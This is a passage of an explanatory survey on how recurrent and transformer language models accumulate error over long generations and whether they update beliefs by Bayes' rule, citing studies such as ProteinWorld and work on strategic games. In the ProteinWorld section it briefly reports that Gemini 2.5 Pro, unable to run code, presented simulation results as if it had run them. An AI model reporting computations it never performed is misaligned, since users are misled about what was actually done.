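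To see why an exact count takes so much memory, feed the machine a known continuation. Each change in the count equals the new bit minus the bit leaving the window, so the successive counts reveal all the old bits. The state must therefore have contained them. If a typical error of $E$ is acceptable, the counts reveal only the totals of blocks of old bits, and the memory needed is of order

$$\frac{n}{1+E^2}+\log n.$$

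| Task for a window of 512 bits | Memory in bits |
|---|---|
| Write the count down once | 10 |
| Keep it exact | 512 |
| Keep the error below 2.5 on every sequence | between 102 and 174 |
| Keep the root-mean-square error below 2.5 | at most 47 |

The 47-bit method stores the number of 1s in each of the last six complete 99-bit blocks and in the current partial block. When part of the oldest block has left the window, it treats that block's 1s as evenly spread. It also needs a clock to locate the block boundaries, which would take another seven bits. If the stream repeated the same 512 bits forever, the number of 1s in the window would never change, and storing it would take only ten bits.

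### Students with a fixed-size state

The lower bound for generation also applies to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's forecasts. The teacher may be a transformer and the student a recurrent or state-space model. For a fixed prompt, if the student's state can take $K_j$ values at step $j$, Feng and Meng's bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})\ \ge\ 2\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\mathcal{D}_{K_j}(\mu_j),$$

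where $\mu_j$ is the distribution of the teacher's next-token forecasts at that step. A student with $b$ bits of persistent memory has at most $2^b$ states. If $\mathcal{D}_K$ falls as $K^{-2/d}$, holding the total error constant takes $d/2$ more bits each time the continuation doubles in length. The exponent $d$ reflects how many independent ways the teacher's forecasts vary, and Feng and Meng do not measure it for any language model.

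A transformer that keeps its whole context stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the text. It never has to represent two different histories with the same state, so the bound no longer forces any loss, though its forecasts can still be wrong for other reasons.

The fixed-size states of current models are also very large. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, count 37.7 million numbers in the recurrent state of Qwen3.8-27B, which combines recurrent layers with attention. At 32 bits each, these take up 1.2 billion bits, enough to store about 67 million tokens exactly from a vocabulary of 250,000. At ordinary lengths, such a model does not have to merge histories, and the bound on its loss is effectively zero. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that partly recurrent students performed about as well on standard tests as their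 transformer teachers, including Llama-3.1-8B. That result is compatible with the theory, but test scores do not measure the total KL divergence.

### Rounding the state of real models

Engineers often store recurrent states with fewer bits to save memory, which means rounding them after every generated token. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of this rounding on Qwen3.8-27B.

| Storage of the recurrent state | Accuracy, short answers | Accuracy, long generation |
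|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per number | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| 6 bits, simple rounding | 82.5% | 45.0% |
| about 6 bits, STEPQuant | 87.5% | 80.6% |

The long tasks differ from the short ones in more than length, so this comparison does not isolate accumulated error. A better test is to run the model on the same text with and without rounding. After a 2,048-token prompt, simple rounding to 6 bits raised the loss per token by 0.10 over the first 256 forecasts and by 2.10 over the last 256 of 6,144. In Kimi-Linear, a similar hybrid, the increase grew from 0.02 to 0.14.

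This is worse than the accumulation in Feng and Meng's theorem. Their rounded filter has a bounded error at each step, so the total grows at most linearly. Here the error per token itself grew, because parts of the state decay slowly. If each update keeps 60% of the old error, the accumulated error can reach at most 2.5 times a single rounding error. If each update keeps 99.9%, that limit rises to 1,000 times. In Qwen3.8-27B, the parts of the state with longer memory accumulated more error, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

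STEPQuant gives those parts more bits and chooses the rounding scales more carefully. It reduced the average extra loss over all 6,144 forecasts to 0.001 with almost the same memory. The main problem was therefore how the model's bits were used, not a shortage of possible states.

Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, found a much smaller effect. Rounding the state of Qwen-3.5 9B to 6 bits raised the median loss by only 0.004 per token over 2,048 tokens. The rounding scales probably explain much of the difference, although a median can also miss rare large errors. The state is a matrix with one axis for keys and one for values. When Nazari and colleagues used one scale per key at 8 bits, as in Yao and colleagues' simple method, the median loss rose by 0.88, compared with 0.0001 for one scale per value.

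Feng and Meng also tested random rounding, which rounds up or down with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Under rounding to the nearest value, successive errors tended to reinforce one another, as in the alarm example, where the belief returned to 0.7625 every time. Random rounding removes this reinforcement on average. It lowered the median extra loss in all three large models at both 6 and 8 bits, but results in smaller models were mixed. Feng and Meng leave open whether randomised updates reduce the memory that generation requires.

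### When old errors never fade

Feng and Meng's guarantee for questions relies on the influence of the source's past fading over time. The lamp controlled by a switch doesn't meet this condition, because its starting state always matters. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, study such tasks in networks with affine updates, where each token multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector. These networks include Mamba and linear attention.

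Two presses return the lamp to its original state. If the network represents "on" and "off" exactly, the combined update for two presses must map each representation to itself. An affine update that does this also leaves every point on the line between them unchanged. A state that an error has moved 10% of the way from "off" to "on" therefore stays there, and later errors add to the displacement. A nonlinear update can pull the state back toward "off".

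Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens from three tasks: the lamp, counting modulo six, and the order of three objects. Both nonlinear recurrent networks were still at least 90% accurate at 1,000 tokens on every task. Most affine networks failed earlier, and Mamba-3 never got beyond 300 tokens. A few affine networks reached 1,000 tokens on some tasks, so an update that cannot correct errors may still make them small enough for the network to stay accurate for a long time.

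### Errors that enter the text

Errors still build up when a transformer keeps the whole context, because that context includes its own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested transformers with up to about 70 billion parameters that had not been tuned to follow instructions. The entropy of the models' next-token predictions rose as they generated up to 1,024 tokens. Their log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the same length, so a test on human text alone would have missed the problem.

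According to the fitted trends, a model ten times larger has only about 11% less of this error on ordinary text, but 50% less on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally samples a token it rarely saw in training, which leaves it with an unfamiliar context. Tuning models to follow instructions lowered their entropy, and in the largest models it became too low.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures a related effect in a distilled model that handles images and text. The student's accumulated divergence from its teacher was larger on the student's own output than on reference text, and the gap widened with length. Feng and Meng's sum runs over text the teacher would generate, so it leaves out this additional divergence.

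*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) provides the closest test of their distinction between questions and generation in language models. It compares matched models that predict a distant future state with and without feeding each predicted state back in. The models without feedback were more accurate at long horizons. When the researchers inserted a false fact, the models with feedback continued to carry it forward, while its effect faded in models that reasoned through the intermediate steps without feedback.

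However, the error rate can change during a continuation. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, about 37% of 1,000-token outputs would be correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this calculation fits transformers poorly, since they can look back over their output, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence.

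## Do large language models update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

Large language models often break Bayes' rule when they have to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Some match the exact answer if they can reason first and the problem states every probability they need. The models' errors do not all go in the same direction, and limited capacity is only one possible cause.

Researchers can test a model's updating in two ways. If they know the prior and the probabilities of the evidence, they can calculate the correct posterior and compare the model's beliefs with it. They can also check whether the model's beliefs are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

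### Beliefs should not drift predictably

People who follow Bayes' rule cannot expect their confidence to rise tomorrow, because they would already have raised it today. Take the coin whose bias towards heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. After one head, the Bayes predictor gives another head a probability of 0.68. If the next flip is a head, the forecast rises to 0.765, and if it is a tail, the forecast falls to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, the two later forecasts average 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, which is the current forecast. In general, a belief $b_t$ must satisfy

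$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1}\mid\text{evidence up to }t\,]=b_t.$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The rule applies to beliefs about something fixed, such as a coin's bias. Forecasts of a source that changes over time can drift even when they are correct. After one alarm, the chance of another from the alarm source is 0.692 at the next step but only 0.615 at the step after that, because the regime may switch. Passing the test is also weak evidence of correct updating, since a predictor that never updates its beliefs passes too.

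Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed a model 50 coin flips, let it continue the series many times, and checked whether its later flips had the same average as its first ones. With 25 new flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 new flips, failures were more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

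Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations because long ones give a model more chances to make an error. If each step had a 1% chance of an error, 22% of 25-step continuations would contain at least one, and 63% of 100-step continuations would. The researchers also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as the models saw more coin flips. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than in a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

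They conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, but the models' failures on their test show only that the models did not treat the flips as exchangeable, that is, as a sequence whose order carries no information. A model that samples from its own forecasts always defines some joint distribution over sequences, and its forecasts follow from that distribution by Bayes' rule. Ordinary text presumably contains many lists of numbers that trend, repeat or change partway through, and the Bayes predictor for such text would fail this test too.

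### Invented proteins and hidden animals

A comparison with a known posterior avoids this ambiguity if the prompt states all the assumptions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces such a test, called ProteinWorld. Each version has eight fictional classes of protein, whose measurable attributes follow different distributions. The prompt gives the prior, all the distributions and the results of up to six experiments, and the model must state the probability of each class. The versions are newly generated, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

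In a small example with four classes, a single measurement ruled out two. The exact probabilities of the other two were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave them 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the classes correctly but treated evidence of 29 to 1 as less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer. Newer models without reasoning often made this kind of mistake, while the weaker ones did little better than guessing.

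The second task is Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. Nobody can write down the right probability for every possible answer, so the researchers used the model's own judgements of how well each animal fits each answer. They combined these by Bayes' rule and compared the result with the belief the model stated after seeing all the answers together. This tests whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other, so a model with false ideas about animals could still pass.

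Without reasoning, all five models diverged from the exact updates within a few steps on both tasks. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below a Bayesian agent's. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models hardly ever succeeded. Filbry and colleagues attribute this shortfall to bad updating. But each agent also chose its own questions or experiments, so poor choices may explain some of the shortfall.

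With reasoning, the three newer models had KL divergences close to zero on the protein task, regardless of the number of experiments. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout, and its beliefs about animals stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors on the protein task came from arithmetic slips or from models running out of reasoning tokens. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

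A harder version of ProteinWorld has no simple formula for the answer. The attributes depend on one another and the measurements are noisy, so the probability of a result $y$ for class $\theta$ is an integral over all possible attributes $a$:

$$p(y\mid\theta)=\int p(y\mid a)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,da.$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed estimating this integral by random simulation because it could not solve it exactly. It could not run code, but it reported results as if it had run the simulation. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it approximated the integral by hand and wrongly ruled out two classes. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation.

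| Protein class | Exact probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

A probability of exactly zero is especially harmful because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the new evidence, so no later result can raise it.

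Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already update complex beliefs in scientific research. Their results support this for problems where someone has already specified the prior and the probability of every result, but specifying these is a large part of the work in most research.

### Do models update too much or too little?

In the protein examples, Gemma's 0.643 was too cautious and Gemini's 0.847 was far too confident. Other experiments also give mixed results, and some of their apparent errors may not be errors.

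*The Shape of Beliefs* tested how a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, reacts to a sudden change in the mean of a series of numbers. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then jumped to 700, and Llama's forecasts soon centred on the new value. An ideal observer that assumes the source never changes would adapt much more slowly, because it averages all the numbers so far. 100 numbers after the jump, it would still estimate the mean at about 336.

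The paper does not test an observer who expects changes, but a rough calculation shows that such an observer would adapt very quickly, as Llama does. Suppose it expects a new mean about once in every 1,000 numbers, with all values from 0 to 999 equally likely. A single number at 700 raises its belief in a change from 0.1% to 43%, and a second raises it to about 99.9%. Llama's speed is therefore not evidence of overreaction.

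Llama's forecasts, however, stayed too widely spread for about 300 tokens after the jump. The change-expecting observer's forecasts would typically be only about 3% too wide after 50 numbers, even if it also had to relearn the spread.

When the series switched back and forth between two means every 1,000 numbers, Llama adapted faster to later switches than to early ones. This fits an observer that gradually learns how the source of the numbers changes. A predictor that used only a short window of recent numbers would also adapt quickly, but it would not get faster over successive switches.

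The evidence of overreaction is better for searches in chemistry and biology. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best combination of components in each of seven datasets. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments, then received the results. A separate language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability the first model gave to each component being in the best combination.

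The researchers then applied the martingale test. If components that a model rates highly tend to lose probability in the next round, and those it rates poorly tend to gain, its beliefs were too extreme. But measurement noise produces the same pattern. If noisy readings put a constant belief of 0.7 at 0.75 and then 0.65, it seems to have been too high and then fallen. Akke and colleagues showed this with a simulated Bayesian agent whose correct score is zero. Noisy readings gave the agent a score of −0.035, which wrongly indicates overreaction, and the researchers' correction brought the score to 0.002.

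After the correction, the models still overreacted. Their first update was about three times as large as later ones, but a Bayesian also usually learns the most from the first results, so this alone doesn't prove overreaction. The correction also assumes that errors are unrelated from one round to the next. If the judge made errors that persisted for a few rounds and then faded, a rational agent would appear to overreact even after the correction. On the other hand, beliefs inferred from the models' choices of experiments largely agreed with those inferred from their reasoning.

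Knowledge of chemistry does not explain the overreaction, which was similar when the researchers replaced the names of chemicals with neutral labels and when they disguised the problem as a choice among unrelated things such as cars, animals and trees. Akke and colleagues also cite an opposite result from He and colleagues (2025), who found that models drifted back towards their initial beliefs when they reasoned repeatedly without new data. Noise cannot explain that result, because noise makes the score look more like overreaction.

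A confident answer can easily be mistaken for a bad update, as an example with older models shows. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimates who is the pilot, is told that one of them recently spoke to air traffic control, and estimates again. The second estimate was 95% or higher in 75.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 89.3% of Claude's.

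The models also had to estimate what share of pilots and what share of flight attendants speak to air traffic control. In almost every session, their estimates made the evidence infinitely strong, typically because they put the share of flight attendants at zero. Bayes' rule then requires a final belief of 100%, whatever the prior, so the models that answered 95% had updated too little given their own estimates.

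Flight attendants may sometimes speak to air traffic control, but a small correction for this would hardly change the answer. If all pilots and 2% of flight attendants did so, a 30% prior that someone is a pilot would still rise to about 96%.

### Updates that shrink over a long game

In a strategic game, a player must work out what kind of opponent it faces and then act on that belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined both steps in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a repeated game with two possible moves, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player has a secret identity.

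The researchers trained linear probes to read hidden facts about the game from the models' activations, and they also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tests. In the fifth, which concerned a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from hundreds of games with the right answers, while the models answered without such training. But that training does not fully explain the probes' accuracy. A linear predictor trained on the raw information in the prompt came close to matching the probes only in estimating how often the opponent chose each move. For harder quantities, such as the opponent's type, it stayed near chance.

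To test the updates, the researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. If $\pi_z(a_t)$ is the probability that an opponent of type $z$ makes the move $a_t$, the belief $b_t$ should satisfy

$$\log\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')}-\log\frac{b_{t-1}(z)}{b_{t-1}(z')}=\log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}.$$

If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds on the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20.

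Early in the game, the beliefs decoded from Llama changed by about the right amount, and they followed Bayes' rule much better than its stated beliefs did. Later updates were too small. By round 10 of the repeated game, the correlation between the decoded updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and the word game, it had fallen that far by the third turn.

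Some of this decline may be reasonable. In the repeated game, the model is told in the basic prompt that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponent never does. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the opponent's type but thinks there is a 10% chance that the type changes each round. Its belief first drops to 82%, and an A then raises it to 90.1%. If the type were fixed, the same A would raise the belief from 90% to 94.7%. A model that believed the prompt would therefore seem to underreact more as it became more confident. The test also uses log odds, and Wen and colleagues proved for a simple source that even large errors in log odds can be harmless when a belief is close to certainty.

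The models also played worse than their beliefs allowed. In about 95% of games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and best responses to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the rest. The models' play also fell short of what their stated beliefs allowed, so the failure does not depend on the probes' advantage. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which left no room to work out the best move.

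Changing the belief represented in the models' activations had a limited effect on their play. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations towards a different opponent strategy in the repeated game, the models' play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more but did not reliably increase their payoffs.

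### When a wrong belief leads to a wrong decision

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the cost of a wrong belief from the cost of failing to act on it. Let $p^*$ be the true probability of an event and $a^*$ the best action given that probability. The model states a probability $\hat p$ and takes the action $\hat a$, while $a^{\hat p}$ is the action that would be best if its stated probability were right. If $L(a,p)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ at probability $p$, the avoidable cost is

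$$L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)=\underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{wrong belief}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{not acting on the belief}}.$$

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 8 and a missed event a loss of 2, so that a warning is worthwhile only if the event has a probability above 0.8. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is 2.4 with a warning and 1.4 without one. A model that states 0.75 and gives no warning still takes the better action, so its error adds no expected loss. If it states 0.9 and gives a warning, its wrong belief adds 1. If it states 0.75 and gives a warning anyway, the expected loss also rises by 1, but this is because the action contradicts the stated belief. The added loss from acting against a stated belief can even be negative, when that action happens to be better than the one the belief supports.

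In the main test, the models saw a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and had to judge a new case. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in belief or action when they reasoned. With three and five features, models like these began to make consequential mistakes, mainly because their beliefs were wrong.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had trouble acting on its beliefs. Even in the easiest cases, where the researchers told it the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time. With medium reasoning effort, it did so reliably.

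The biochemical searches show how updating can affect an agent that chooses its own evidence. Akke and colleagues found that the models kept proposing combinations similar to ones they had already tested, even though 92% of their reasoning traces contained a stated intention to explore. No setup clearly beat the average of the standard statistical methods.

The researchers then removed the list of past results from the prompt and let the models use those results only through a statistical tool. The models explored more, but their performance did not clearly improve. This setup also prevented the models from filtering the tool's suggestions, so the list itself may not explain all of the extra exploration.

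### Training towards Bayesian answers

Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule, but the result depends on the training target. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

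The first version was the original model. The second had learned to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the third had learned to predict the user's true choice, which even that assistant sometimes gets wrong.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Agreement with the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|
| Original | near chance (0.33) |
| Trained on users' true choices | 0.69 |
| Trained on Bayesian recommendations | 0.84 |

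A model may learn more from the Bayesian recommendations because they depend only on the evidence so far. A true choice also depends on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed, which makes it a noisier training target.

Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Suppose 60% of plausible users like flight A best and dislike flight C, the other 40% like C best and dislike A, and everyone likes flight B almost as much as their favourite. A is the most likely choice, but B has the highest expected utility, so the Bayesian assistant recommends B. A model trained on true choices would learn to answer A, which would be scored as wrong.

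Probes also recovered more accurate beliefs about the user from the Bayes-trained model than from the model trained on true choices. Before the last round, the KL divergence from the exact beliefs was 0.25 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. Transferring beliefs from the first model to the second made the second's recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than the first's. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training improved both the beliefs and the way the model turns them into recommendations.

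Sun and colleagues found that these two abilities can improve separately. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes.

Rewarding accurate beliefs improved the model's stated beliefs. It also improved decisions, but much less when the researchers asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations, where the model could not see the belief it had stated. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly changed the stated beliefs. The model may have learned a rule that goes straight from the evidence to the action.

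Training that rewarded beliefs on half of the examples and decisions on the other half improved both, in separate and combined conversations. In tests on the artificial data, the main findings also held for costs that were not used in training. These experiments covered models with about eight billion parameters, so they do not show how much frontier models would gain.

### How much is due to limited capacity?

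Gemma 4 31B calculated the protein probabilities correctly only when it reasoned. Its weights are the same either way, which suggests that it was limited by computation when it didn't reason. Reasoning may help for the same reason that small transformers did better when they wrote down their beliefs. But the protein task also requires difficult arithmetic, which even a person who understood Bayes' rule perfectly would struggle to do immediately.

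Sobotka and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent correctly more than 75% of the time when this required a single comparison, but less than 65% of the time when it required separate estimates for two kinds of round. The tasks differed in more than the number of steps, so the drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence of limited depth.

All three versions of Gemma had the same architecture and number of parameters, and one fine-tuned version reached 0.84 on the flight recommendations. Limited capacity therefore does not explain the original model's near-chance score or the 0.69 of the model trained on true choices. It could still explain the remaining gap between 0.84 and perfect agreement.

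The way researchers ask for a belief can greatly affect a model's answer. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, most sets were inconsistent, as when a model might give two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, Gemma 4 31B was inconsistent in only one of 30 cases. Question order also mattered in a hospital version of Vitali and Banaji's experiment. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when it had first stated how common surgery was among doctors and nurses, but the median was 95% when that question came last. The model and the evidence about the case were the same, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

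Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is another possible cause. On coin flips, the largest GPT-3 model passed the martingale test more often than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why the later models did worse. But in the strategic games, the models had broadly the same problems before and after they were tuned to follow instructions.

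A model may also make different assumptions about the source. In Sun and colleagues' main test, the true probability depended only on how many features were present, but a model could assume that each combination has its own probability. When the researchers scored the same beliefs under that assumption, the loss from wrong beliefs fell. Some of the errors with several features may therefore have come from a different prior rather than a failure to apply Bayes' rule.

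The three-part split of the loss shows that researchers have to measure approximation error by comparing a model with the Bayes predictor for the model's own prior. ProteinWorld comes closest to this, because its prompt states the prior and the probability of every result. Errors there are large without reasoning and nearly disappear with it, which is the best evidence in these studies for a limit on computation. Even ProteinWorld measures only stated beliefs, however. If probes found the correct probabilities in the activations of a model that was not reasoning, the errors would come from how the model reports its beliefs. Otherwise, a limit on computation would be the more likely explanation.
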